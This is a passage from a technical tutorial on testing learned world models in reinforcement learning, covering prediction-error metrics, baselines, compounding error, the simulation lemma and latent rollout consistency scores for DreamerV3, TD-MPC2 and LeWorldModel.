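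He et al., who found MuZero's models less accurate for unfamiliar policies, also checked the easiest case, in which a model evaluates the agent's own current policy. They trained 30 agents each for cart-pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 for Breakout. The value errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon, even though no test went beyond the rollout length used in training, which was ten steps for cart-pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout.

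MuZero's models therefore did not meet the weaker standard even for the policy that had produced their data. This failure came from training and does not show that the standard is wrong. But a tester cannot assume that a model gives correct values just because its loss was designed to encourage them.

He and colleagues warn against extending the result of their 2023 study to agents with additional losses. TD-MPC2 is one such agent, since its training also compares predicted latents with encoded ones. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), a study of two board games and three Atari games, similarly found that MuZero's latent dynamics could become inaccurate over longer rollouts, but that the agent still played well because planning corrected the errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the 2023 study when it warns that MuZero's model may be unreliable for very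 different policies.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Researchers make many different claims about world models, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Yu and colleagues rank the common tests in eight levels by how directly they bear on whether a model helps an agent make decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the output look like a realistic image or video? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
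| L1: logged-future prediction | Does the prediction match a recorded future? | Pixel or latent error |
| L2: semantic alignment | Does the rollout fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by a vision-language model |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does the rollout obey basic physics and geometry? | Checks on contact, depth and object permanence |
| L4: action controllability | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Comparison of different actions from the same starting point |
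| L5: reward and value fidelity | Does the model predict reward, success or value accurately? | Reward accuracy, value error |
| L6: policy ranking | Does the model rank policies as the real environment does? | Rank correlation |
| L7: better decisions | Does using the model improve planning or policies? | Planning success, improvement over a baseline policy |

Yu and colleagues treat L0 to L3 as diagnostics of the model's output. L4 is the first level that tests the effects of actions the agent could have taken but did not. L5 to L7 give the most direct evidence that a model is useful for decisions. A model does not have to pass the levels in order. LeWorldModel, for example, does not need to produce images, so a poor result at L0 would be weak evidence of how well it plans.

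Their main complaint is that researchers often use evidence for one claim to support a stronger one. Many robotics papers, for example, present a world model as a place to train policies, but test the model itself mainly by comparing its images with recorded video. That is L1 evidence, and it doesn't show what the model predicts when a new policy takes different actions. The papers usually report the trained policy's success too, but that, like any return, depends on more than the model's accuracy. Other papers show that a model ranks a fixed set of policies correctly, which is L6 evidence, but an optimiser working inside the model may still find new policies that score well only because of the model's errors.

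Yu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which tasks, policies, actions and horizon a model is for, and how it will be used. They also advise against a combined score in which attractive video can make up for a failure at L4 or above. They accept that a lower-level score can be a good proxy if it has been shown to track a higher one. An engineer who only needs to choose the better of two complete systems may need just their final success rates.

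The ladder ranks evidence by its relevance to decisions, not to accuracy. The model without the lamp could do very well at L7 on the original task. Yu and colleagues call L7 evidence entangled and suggest reading it alongside L4 to L6. They give tests of what a latent preserves no level of their own because they think these tests cut across the ladder. For judging whether a model captures the true dynamics, those tests and L4 are more informative than a good result at L7.

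### Choosing a standard

The best argument for the weaker standard is that models have limited capacity, so a model that has to represent every detail may have too little left for the details that affect reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a communications network that uses drones. A model that predicts users' positions accurately but misses the moments when the network becomes too slow is of little use for controlling the network.

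Grimm and colleagues tested this argument in their 2020 paper. Using data collected with a random policy, they trained some models of restricted capacity to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible and others for value equivalence. They then found a policy with each model and ran it in the real environment. In Four Rooms and in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, value-equivalent models led to better policies at every capacity, with the largest advantage at the lowest capacity.

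Those tests used the true value functions of random policies, which an agent would not normally know. Further tests used functions sampled from those the agent could represent. Value-equivalent models still did better in most cases, including cart-pole with neural networks. However, every policy was evaluated on the task for which its model had learned the rewards. The experiments therefore measured the benefit of specialising a model for one task, but not the disadvantage of doing so if the task changes.

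He et al. suggest that specialising a model may hurt its performance even on the original task. Rewards and values provide a less detailed training signal than observations do. They suspect that models trained with losses based on reconstruction, or on agreement between latents, may generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

A tester can also apply the two conditions for faithfulness to a shorter list of variables, rather than to every detail or only the reward. Those variables, together with the action, must be enough to predict their own future values. The cart and pole qualify without the lamp, because the lamp never affects them. A list that includes the pole's angle but omits its angular velocity does not qualify, because the next angle depends on that velocity.

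If a controller will only ever perform one task, its model only has to give correct values for the policies the controller might plausibly adopt. If people will use the model for tasks nobody has specified yet, or to check whether a plan is safe, the list of what it has to get right should include every variable those uses might involve.

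## Measuring prediction error over one step and over long rollouts

Once a tester has decided which variables a model must predict correctly, the most direct check is to compare its predictions with what happened. The basic test has five steps.

1. Collect trajectories that played no part in training, using a policy that reaches a wide range of states.
2. Give the frozen model the first few observations of a trajectory, so that it can compute a starting latent.
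3. Roll it forward under the recorded actions, without any further observations.
4. Measure the distance between prediction and recording at each horizon, and average over many trajectories.
5. Score some simple baselines on the same trajectories.

This is an open-loop test. *MHWA* (2026) applies it to Atari games, using only the recorded actions so that the error reflects the model's dynamics and not a difference between policies.

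The number of starting observations can greatly affect a model's rollout error. In *Neural Motion Simulator*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the dynamics model from DreamerV3 on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its mean squared error over the next 16 steps was 0.87 when it started from one real step and 0.19 when it started from five. If a recurrent model is given too few starting observations, a tester may mistake a poor starting latent for poor dynamics.

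### Choosing the test trajectories

Learned models tend to be most accurate close to their own agent's behaviour, as the MuZero experiments showed, so more recordings of the same agent are an easy test. For example, a skilled cart-pole controller keeps the pole within a few degrees of upright. A model could predict recordings of that controller almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a pole at 60 degrees, because the pole never reaches that angle in the recordings. *Deep SPI* (2025) makes the general point that we can be sure of a model's average accuracy only on the data its policy collected.

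Hao and colleagues trained DreamerV3's dynamics on two kinds of data and tested both versions on two kinds of trajectory. The table gives the mean squared error on Cheetah for predictions that start from five real steps.

| Training data | Random actions, 16 steps | Random actions, 100 steps | TD-MPC2 policy, 16 steps | TD-MPC2 policy, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's own experience | 6.53 | 5.85 | 4.89 | 9.43 |
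| Random actions | 0.19 | 0.23 | 11.13 | 4.56 |

The version trained on random data was 34 times more accurate at 16 steps when the test actions were random. When the test used the behaviour of a trained TD-MPC2 policy, which was new to both versions, this version was less accurate at 16 steps and more accurate at 100. Random actions probably seldom make the robot run, so a test that used only random actions would have missed the weakness at 16 steps. Hao and colleagues conclude that models trained on random data generalise better overall, but the 16-step result on the TD-MPC2 policy's behaviour is an exception.

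A good test set mixes data from random actions, policies of different skill, and the policy that will eventually use the model. The tester should report the error for each source separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), for example, trains a model on one dataset and tests it on five from the same environment. Keeping whole episodes out of training also helps, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a random split by frame would put near-copies of the training data into the test set.

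A world model's measured accuracy can also go out of date as the policy changes. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports that in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, a fixed world model predicted 81% of observations exactly early in the policy's training, but only 68% later, when the policy behaved differently. A model that kept training on new data stayed at 84–86%. Each model was tested on the states its own policy visited, so the gap between the two is only approximate, but the fixed model clearly got worse at predicting its own agent's observations.

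### One-step and k-step error

The one-step error compares a prediction made from the real current state with the real next state:

e₁ = ‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖

The k-step error makes the same comparison after the model has run for k steps on its own predictions:

eₖ = ‖ŝₜ₊ₖ − sₜ₊ₖ‖

Some researchers average the error over the whole rollout, as Hao and colleagues do, while others report it at each step. Reporting it at each step is more informative because an average can hide a late failure. Units also matter, because an angular velocity of 5 radians per second would outweigh a cart position of 0.2 metres in the combined error. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) therefore rescales every state variable to a range of 0 to 1 before computing the error.

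A latent world model predicts latents rather than states, so the tester can't compare its predictions directly with the state sₜ₊ₖ. The tester can instead compare the predicted latents with those the encoder computes from later observations, which is the basis of latent rollout consistency. The tester can also fit a small map from latents to known variables or, if the model has a decoder, compare the decoded images with the real ones.

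### Why image scores miss small objects

Four measures of image error are common, and *BWCache* (2025) gives formulas for the last three.

- Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference over every pixel value.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 · log₁₀(R² / MSE), where R is the largest possible pixel value. It is in decibels, and higher is better.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, using the means, variances and covariance of their pixel values. Identical images score 1.
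- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained vision network and averages the squared differences between their internal features. Lower is better.

Suppose a black Pong screen of 64 by 64 pixels contains a white ball that covers four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If a model leaves out the ball, four of the 4,096 pixels are wrong, so the MSE is 4/4,096, or about 0.001, and the PSNR is 30.1 decibels. A second model puts the ball in the right place but gets the brightness of every pixel wrong by 0.04. Its MSE is 0.0016 and its PSNR is 28.0 decibels, so it scores worse on both measures than the model that left out the ball.

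A third model draws the ball a little too far to the left, so that it doesn't overlap the real one. Eight pixels are wrong, four where the ball should be and four where the model drew it, so the MSE is twice as high as for the model that drew no ball. Training on squared error can therefore teach a model to erase a small object whose position it can't predict. SSIM and LPIPS respond to different features, but they also combine differences over the whole image, and most of a Pong screen never changes.

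*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) tested which prediction errors in Atari most affect the return. World models ran for 60 steps under recorded actions, and a separate network inferred rewards and episode endings from each pair of consecutive frames. Liu and Tang then replaced a few of the predicted pairs with real ones and measured how far the error in the return fell. Replacing the pairs around real rewards and endings removed a median of 70% of the error, compared with 17% for the same number of random pairs, even though the median pixel error in those frames was only 0.85 times as large as in the others. Replacing the pairs that had the largest MSE, SSIM or LPIPS errors removed only 11–15%, less than replacing random pairs.

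Replacing the event frames worked better than replacing random ones in 39 of the 44 combinations of model and game data that passed Liu and Tang's reliability checks. Boxing was an exception for DIAMOND. The predicted return was 6.67 when the true return was 2.31, and most of the error came from frames away from the real events, which suggests the model was generating points that were never scored.

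A tester who knows which objects matter can measure the error around them. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) reports the MSE of both the moving region and the whole frame. Lu and colleagues used a similar measure as an extra training loss in Pong. It averages the squared error only over the real ball's pixels, so in the example above a lost ball scores 1, the worst possible value, instead of 0.001. New policies trained on images from the frozen models scored 5.8 to 12.0 points higher for four of the five models, although they all still lost on average. A score limited to the real ball's pixels can't detect an imaginary second ball elsewhere, so the whole-image error is still worth reporting.

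### Baselines

A mean squared error (MSE) of 0.001 may be excellent or useless, depending on how hard the prediction was. Baselines give testers two points of comparison: the error a simpler method would achieve and the lowest error any method could achieve.

| Baseline | What it predicts | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Nothing changes | Whether the model predicts motion better than assuming none |
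| Average | The mean of the data | Whether the model responds to the particular situation |
| Memoriser | What followed the most similar stored situation | Whether the model does more than look up its data |
| Untrained model | The output of the same network with random weights | Whether training contributed anything |
| Oracle | The output of the true simulator | The best score that the measurement allows |

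Persistence is the most important of these for short horizons. A camera that takes 50 pictures a second records little movement between frames, so even a model that has learned nothing about motion can have a tiny one-step error. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* (2017) included this baseline by repeating the last frame. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel's two-room experiment, divides the model's one-step error by the error from predicting no change, so a value below 1 means the model beats persistence.

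Other researchers report a skill score instead:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A skill score compares a model's error with a baseline's. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the baseline score 0. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) shows why this comparison helps. PhysioWorld, a model of intensive-care patients, ran for eight steps on its own predictions while receiving the recorded drug doses. Its error grew from 8.52 to 10.28. The error of the persistence baseline, which predicts no change, grew too, so PhysioWorld's skill relative to it barely changed, from 0.258 to 0.247.

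A flat error curve can be misleading. In the same experiment, the error of another method, CORAL, also grew slowly, but its predictions had shrunk towards the average patient. Their spread was only 0.415, on a scale where 1 matches the real patients. A tester can catch this by comparing the spread of the predictions with that of the data at each horizon.

### When the environment is random

In a random environment, the same starting state and actions can lead to many futures, but the recording contains only one of them. As a result, a model with the correct probabilities can have a higher squared error than a model that is wrong. Suppose a ball bounces to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A model that always predicts 0, where the ball never lands, has a squared error of 1 every time. A model that picks −1 or +1 at random with the correct probabilities has an error of 0 half the time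 and 4 the other half, for an average of 2.

Training on squared error leads to the same result. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) finds that when two futures are equally likely, the deterministic prediction with the lowest squared error is their average, which matches neither. In images, this averaging can blur an object or make it disappear. Liu and Tang trained a deterministic model and a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame, on the same Freeway data. The diffusion model reproduced 94% of the reward events. The deterministic model reproduced 9%, even though it had almost four times as many training updates.

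A fairer test scores the whole predicted distribution. One option is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For the bouncing ball, a model that gives each side a probability of 0.5 has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.69, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 averages 1.20. But many latent world models assign probabilities only to their own latents, and those probabilities can't be compared across models with different latents.

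The energy score avoids this problem because it needs only samples from the model. For a recorded outcome y it is

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent samples and E is the average over them. The left-hand term penalises samples far from what happened, and the other gives credit for spread. Lower is better. The model with the correct odds for the ball scores 1 − ½ = 0.5, while the one that always predicts 0 scores 1. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) explains the property that makes such scores suitable, called strict propriety: on average, only the correct distribution achieves the best possible score.

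Some papers use weaker tests. *Stochastic Variational Video Prediction* drew 100 samples from the model and kept the one closest to the recording. This checks whether the real outcome was among the predictions, but a model can score well by making widely varied predictions. *One Life to Learn* (2025) tests whether a model ranks the true next state above altered versions that break the game's rules. According to *PAWBench* (2026), producing one plausible future is the weakest requirement, and a model can cover every outcome and still assign the wrong probabilities.

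*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) compared world models of a game with randomly moving ghosts and found that the models best at producing legal moves did not have the most accurate probabilities. It measured accuracy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. This was possible because the simulator's exact probabilities were available. Outside a simulator nobody knows the true probabilities, but a tester can still check whether events that a model gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) makes this kind of check for a robot that may pass above or below an obstacle, and also uses the energy score.

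### How errors compound

Even in a deterministic environment, one-step error does not reliably predict error over long rollouts. For example, in one world a single variable x shrinks by 10% at every step, so its next value is 0.9x, but the model has learned 0.95x. In another world x grows by 5% at every step, so its next value is 1.05x, but a second model has learned 1.10x. Starting from x = 1, both models have a one-step error of 0.05.

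| Step | Shrinking world: model's error | Shrinking world: persistence | Growing world: model's error | Growing world: persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 13.1 | 3.3 |

In the shrinking world, the error rises at first and then falls because the true and predicted values both approach zero. In the growing world, the error grows rapidly. Comparing the models with a persistence baseline, which predicts no change, also distinguishes them, whereas one-step error cannot. The model of the shrinking world is more accurate than the baseline at every step, while the model of the growing world ties with it at step 1 and is less accurate after that.

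Prediction error can shrink even when the model has learned the wrong rule. By step 30 in the shrinking world, the predicted value is five times the true one (0.215 against 0.042), but both are so small that the difference between them is small too. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a physics simulation of a spinning object, where the error fell later in the rollout, probably because the object had come to rest.

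Lambert and colleagues tested the pattern with neural networks trained on simple linear systems. They varied the eigenvalues, which determine whether a disturbance dies out or grows. In stable systems the error settled at a steady level, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. Across their experiments, the environment's dynamics affected long-range error more than the model's design or training did. So a 30-step error of 0.2 may be unimpressive for a pendulum coming to rest and very good for a pole balanced upright, and it is safe to compare errors only within the same environment.

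The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on this growth. Let ε be the largest one-step error and L the most by which the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after H steps the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and H = 30, the limit is 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.30 for L = 1 and 1.64 for L = 1.1.

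Which of two real models is more accurate can therefore depend on the horizon, so a comparison at only one horizon could favor either. *HaM-World* (2026) compares a model of that name with TD-MPC2 on four control tasks. HaM-World was more accurate on all four at three and five steps, on two at ten steps and on none at twenty. For Reacher, the two-jointed arm, its error rose from 1.28 at three steps to 14.05 at twenty, while TD-MPC2's rose from 3.34 to 3.68.

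Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off among four types of model, all trained on the same random episodes. They gave each model 10 real steps and had it predict the next 90. MoSim, developed by Hao and colleagues, was very accurate over short horizons, but its error then grew exponentially. Its accuracy also depended on the environment. Its error was 0.63 on the spinning object, against 341.6 for DreamerV3's recurrent design, but it had the largest error of the four in Pong.

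Test rollouts should be at least as long as any that a planner or policy will use, and longer than those in training. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two models of a four-legged robot that were equally convincing up to the 32-step training horizon, with errors of at most 0.03 radians per joint. By step 96 one predicted a meaningless pose, while the other was still within about 0.08 radians at step 160. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), researchers have several ways to reduce compounding error but none that eliminates it.

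### From prediction error to value error

The simulation lemma connects a model's errors to mistakes about value. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any policy, the value computed in the model differs from the true value by at most

ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

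Here ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences in probability) between the predicted and true next-state distributions.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact, and ε_T = 0.01, so the model misplaces at most half a percentage point of probability at each step. The bound on the error in a policy's value is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a model with this small one-step error could be wrong about a policy's value by about half the available range.

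Part of this comes from double counting. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, even on trajectories that have already gone wrong. After 200 steps the running total reaches 2, the largest L1 distance that two distributions can have, and then keeps growing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. Their bound is

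1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same numbers, the bound is 33.1. It cannot be tightened, because the paper constructs a case that reaches it. An agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5% chance per step of moving to a state with no reward and no exit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100 and the model's value is 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

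Guaranteeing that values are within 1 point out of 100 would require an L1 error of about 0.0002, and a guarantee about planning requires an even smaller error. Lobel and Parr show that a policy optimised in the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the value error, or 66.2 points in the example.

The lemma implies that a model with no error gives exact values, that small enough errors guarantee nearly exact values, and that the accuracy required rises steeply as the agent looks further ahead. The bound is only an upper limit on the value error, which may be far smaller, so a large bound is not evidence that a model is bad. The lemma also does not show that the more accurate of two models is better for planning. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a world in which an arbitrarily small transition error reverses the ranking of two actions, though the actions are almost equally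 good, so choosing the wrong one loses little value. It also constructs a world in which the largest possible error leaves every value exact, because the error concerns something that never affects reward, like the lamp beside the cart.

A tester also can't put a measured error into the formula. As Luo and colleagues point out, ε_T is the largest error over all states and actions, while a test measures the average error over its trajectories. They give a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data and adds a penalty for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected that data. This version matches the practical advice about test trajectories, but the penalty is too large for the lemma to be useful. At γ = 0.99, the penalty alone exceeds 100 once the two policies differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.00001.

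The L1 distance between distributions also can't distinguish small errors from large ones when a deterministic model predicts a continuous variable. If the true next angle is 3.00 degrees, the L1 distance is 2 whether the model predicts 3.01 or 90 degrees, because the predicted and true distributions don't overlap in either case. Measures such as the Wasserstein distance work better here because they account for how far apart the outcomes are.

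### Scoring whole trajectories of a pendulum

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Recovered or Memorized?*, which tests TD-MPC2 on swinging up a simulated pendulum. They trained 35 models, with five random seeds in each of seven settings that varied the training horizon, the latent size and the noise added to the data. Because TD-MPC2 has no decoder, they fitted a linear map from its latents to the observations, using states that appeared in neither the training data nor the test.

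They compare trajectories with the discrete Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along the true path and a dog along the predicted one, each free to vary its speed but not to turn back. The distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The Fréchet skill score then divides the total distance by how far the real pendulum moved from its starting point:

FSS = 1 − (sum of Fréchet distances) / (sum of largest true displacements)

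A perfect prediction scores 1. Persistence always scores exactly 0, because the formula divides by persistence's own error.

Francisco and colleagues required a trained model to beat the best of four baselines. Two were memorisers that looked up the most similar stored situation, one by comparing observations and the other by comparing the latents of a separate autoencoder. The other two were an untrained TD-MPC2 network and persistence. The true simulator was the oracle, with a score of 1. The table shows the average scores in the default setting.

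| Predictor | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained TD-MPC2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Best baseline | 0.47 (memoriser) | 0.28 (memoriser) | 0 (persistence) |

At ten steps the trained models scored higher on average than the best baseline in all seven settings, and significantly higher in six. At five steps they were ahead in six settings, but significantly in only two, because the memoriser, which looks up old data, also predicted well over so few steps. At 25 steps they had no significant advantage in any setting. They still scored higher on average than the memoriser in every setting, but did no better than predicting a motionless pendulum. The memoriser was therefore a demanding baseline at five steps and a very weak one at 25, which is a good reason to use several baselines.

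To make the scores easier to interpret, Francisco and colleagues also ran simulators with deliberately wrong physics. They changed the strength of gravity, damping and control by increasing amounts, and the ten-step score fell from 0.95 for the smallest change to 0.59 for the largest, where gravity could be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. The default TD-MPC2 models scored about the same as these badly distorted simulators. The researchers warn that models with equal scores don't necessarily capture the physics equally well, since they can be wrong in different ways.

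The Fréchet distance also doesn't penalize timing errors. A predicted pendulum that follows the right path too slowly can score well, but a controller that relied on it would push at the wrong moment. Ordinary k-step error would show the delay, so the two measures complement each other. The linear map may make the models look worse than they are, because it can't recover information that the latents encode nonlinearly. A separate test, in which the researchers altered the latents directly, gave less favourable results.

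### Error growth on a real robot

Experiments on real robots often lack both a record of the true state and a simulator that could supply it. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, which studies a robot arm learning to push a block. Their system, MPAIL2, learns a latent world model from camera images and learns its own reward by comparing the robot's behaviour with human-operated demonstrations. It plans seven steps ahead.

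The researchers took a model from partway through training and tested it on 99 episodes that the robot recorded later. They rolled the latents forward under the actions the robot had taken, computed the learned reward from the predicted latents, and compared it with the reward computed from the real images. After one step, the error was 7% of the reward's normal spread within an episode, and after seven steps it was 43%, so the later steps of each plan relied on much less accurate rewards than the first. Early in training, repeating the last reward was more accurate than using the model at every horizon beyond one step, but the model later became more accurate.

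The recordings came from the same robot as it continued to learn, so they tested the model on fairly familiar behaviour. The reference values also came from MPAIL2's own encoder and reward network, not from measurements of the block. As in the lamp example, anything the encoder leaves out is missing from both the predictions and the reference values.

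## Comparing predicted latents with later observations

Comparing predicted latents with those encoded from later observations requires neither a decoder nor a record of the true state. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) makes this comparison over 50 environment steps on four tasks. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider proposed latent rollout consistency (LRC) as a standard score for the comparison and applied it to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

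### How to compute the score

1. Encode the start of each test episode to get a starting latent.
2. Roll the latent dynamics forward for H steps under the recorded actions, with no further observations.
3. Encode the real observations up to the same moment to get the target latent.
4. For each coordinate of the latent, compute R squared across the episodes.
5. Average these scores, giving more weight to coordinates whose targets vary more.

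In symbols, let zₑⱼ be coordinate j of the target latent in episode e, ẑₑⱼ the prediction, and z̄ⱼ the average target over all episodes. Then

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σₑ (zₑⱼ − ẑₑⱼ)² / Vⱼ, where Vⱼ = Σₑ (zₑⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

LRC(H) = Σⱼ Vⱼ R²ⱼ / Σⱼ Vⱼ

For example, one coordinate might have targets of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in five episodes, while the model predicts −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The predictions are off by 1 in the first and last episodes, so the squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances of the targets from their mean add up to 10, so R squared is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

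A score of 100% means that every prediction was exact. A model that always predicts the average target scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0. The score for predicting no change depends on the horizon. It can come close to 100% over one or two steps, but it is −100% over a long horizon if the starting latents are uncorrelated with the later ones and have the same spread.

The weighting can hide a serious error. Suppose the latent in the example has a second coordinate, with targets from −0.2 to 0.2, and the model predicts them in reverse order. That coordinate has an R squared of −3, but its weight is 0.1, compared with 10 for the first coordinate, so the LRC drops only from 0.80 to 0.76. An unweighted average would be −1.1. If the pole's angular velocity mostly affected a coordinate like this, the model could get the velocity backwards with little effect on the score. In *world2vec*,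 Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) use the weighted average in their main results and the unweighted one in their ablations, and they advise comparing scores only within a table.

R squared divides the squared error by the spread of the targets, so unlike raw latent error, it doesn't depend on the scale of the latents. If an encoder halves every latent, the squared error falls to a quarter even though no prediction has improved, but R squared stays the same. *Fast LeWorldModel* reports a lower latent error than LeWorldModel at every step it evaluated, but this comparison is fair only if the two models' latents have a similar spread.

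DreamerV3 samples its latents, so one rollout is only one of many possible futures. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore start 500 rollouts from the same posterior, replay the recorded actions in each, and average the predicted latents at every step. The average suits a score based on squared error, as in the earlier bouncing ball example. They also plot the best of the 500 rollouts, chosen with knowledge of the outcome, as an upper bound.

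### Why the score needs state decoding beside it

In a set of cart-pole recordings, the track might have a different colour in every episode but never change colour during one. A model that encodes only the colour and predicts by copying the latent forward would then have an LRC of 100% at every horizon, even though its latents contain nothing about the cart or the pole.

LRC tests only the first condition for a faithful model and does not detect information the encoder has dropped. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also test whether a probe can recover positions and velocities from the latents.

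A milder version of the problem appeared in real models. Schmidt and colleagues trained one kind of world model on cart-pole images. Lengthening the training rollouts from 1 step to 40 greatly improved its predictions, raising the LRC one second ahead from 0 to 88.9%. But the share of the state's variance that a decoder could recover from the latents barely rose, from 38.4% to 38.9%.

The same researchers report a second score, equivariance accuracy (EQA), which does not need the true state. They find the predicted latent's nearest neighbour among the encoded frames of the episode and 512 random training frames. The prediction counts as correct only if that neighbour is the frame that occurred at the predicted time. An encoder that kept only the track's colour would do badly, because all the frames of an episode would share one latent. However, EQA can be too strict, since two frames a fiftieth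 of a second apart may look almost the same.

### Three constructed failures

To find out how the measures respond to known faults, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built cart-pole planners that used the exact equations of motion instead of a learned model. At every decision, each planner simulated 50 random action sequences for 50 steps each and carried out the first action of the best one. They then added noise to one part at a time, at 15 levels from zero to half of each variable's typical scale.

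In the first construction, the latent is the true state and the noise is in the dynamics. State decoding stays perfect while the LRC and the return fall, so this case isolates prediction errors, which probes alone would miss.

The second also has noisy dynamics, but the planner works with a scrambled version of the state. The scrambling is nonlinear and invertible, so it changes how the state is encoded without losing information. The dynamics and their noise are translated into the new coordinates. A linear probe now underrates the latents because a weighted sum can't recover the state they contain. Neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe can detect the noise, because the scrambling is the same at every noise level. LRC still detects bad dynamics because it makes no assumption about how the latents encode the state.

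The third construction keeps the dynamics exact and adds noise to the encoder. This is the case in which replanning could keep the return high despite a poor LRC at 30 steps. The LRC is low because noise enters both the starting latent and the target, and even perfect dynamics cannot predict fresh noise in the target. If the noise is half as large as a variable's own spread, it adds 0.25 to a variance of 1, so the best possible score for that variable is 1 − 0.25/1.25, or 80%. A low LRC can therefore come from either the encoder or the dynamics, and state decoding helps to tell which.

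### DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

The main experiment covers three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. The tasks are swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a cart-pole, and moving the tip of Reacher's arm to a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each of the three models on each task with either the true state or images as input, using four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 trained models. The original LeWorldModel accepts only images, so they wrote a version for state inputs.

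For each task they recorded 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps. To avoid recording only skilled behaviour, they used random actions rather than actions from a trained controller. The actions varied smoothly, with occasional bursts of large ones, and the episodes began at a wide range of angles.

The table gives the cart-pole results, where the highest possible return is 1,000. The velocity error is again a percentage of the shuffled-label control's error. The returns for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 from images are the ones Schmidt and colleagues report for the same agents, also with four seeds.

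| Model | Input | LRC at 10 steps | Return | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 871 | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 899 | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 894 | 11.5% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 757 | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 151 | 10.2% |

With the true state as input, all three models predict well over ten steps and earn high returns. At 30 steps, the LRC is 81.9% for DreamerV3, 83.4% for TD-MPC2 and 99.9% for LeWorldModel. With images as input, accurate prediction and high return no longer go together. TD-MPC2's predictions explain less than a third of the variation in its latents after ten steps, yet its return is about 900. LeWorldModel predicts its latents far better but rarely gets the pole upright.

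The paper's abstract concludes that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. The table supports this for the models that learn from images, but the claim is too strong for LeWorldModel with the true state as input, which has an LRC of 99.9% at 30 steps, a velocity error below 1% and a return of 757.

The comparison is not quite even because the models trained on different data. LeWorldModel trained on 2,000 recorded episodes, half from the same random process as the test episodes and half from a skilled TD-MPC2 agent. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on their own experience, so their training data was less like the random actions in the test. This may explain some of LeWorldModel's lead, but it cannot easily explain TD-MPC2's score of 29.6%, because the version of TD-MPC2 with state inputs also learned from its own experience and scored 97.4% on the same test.

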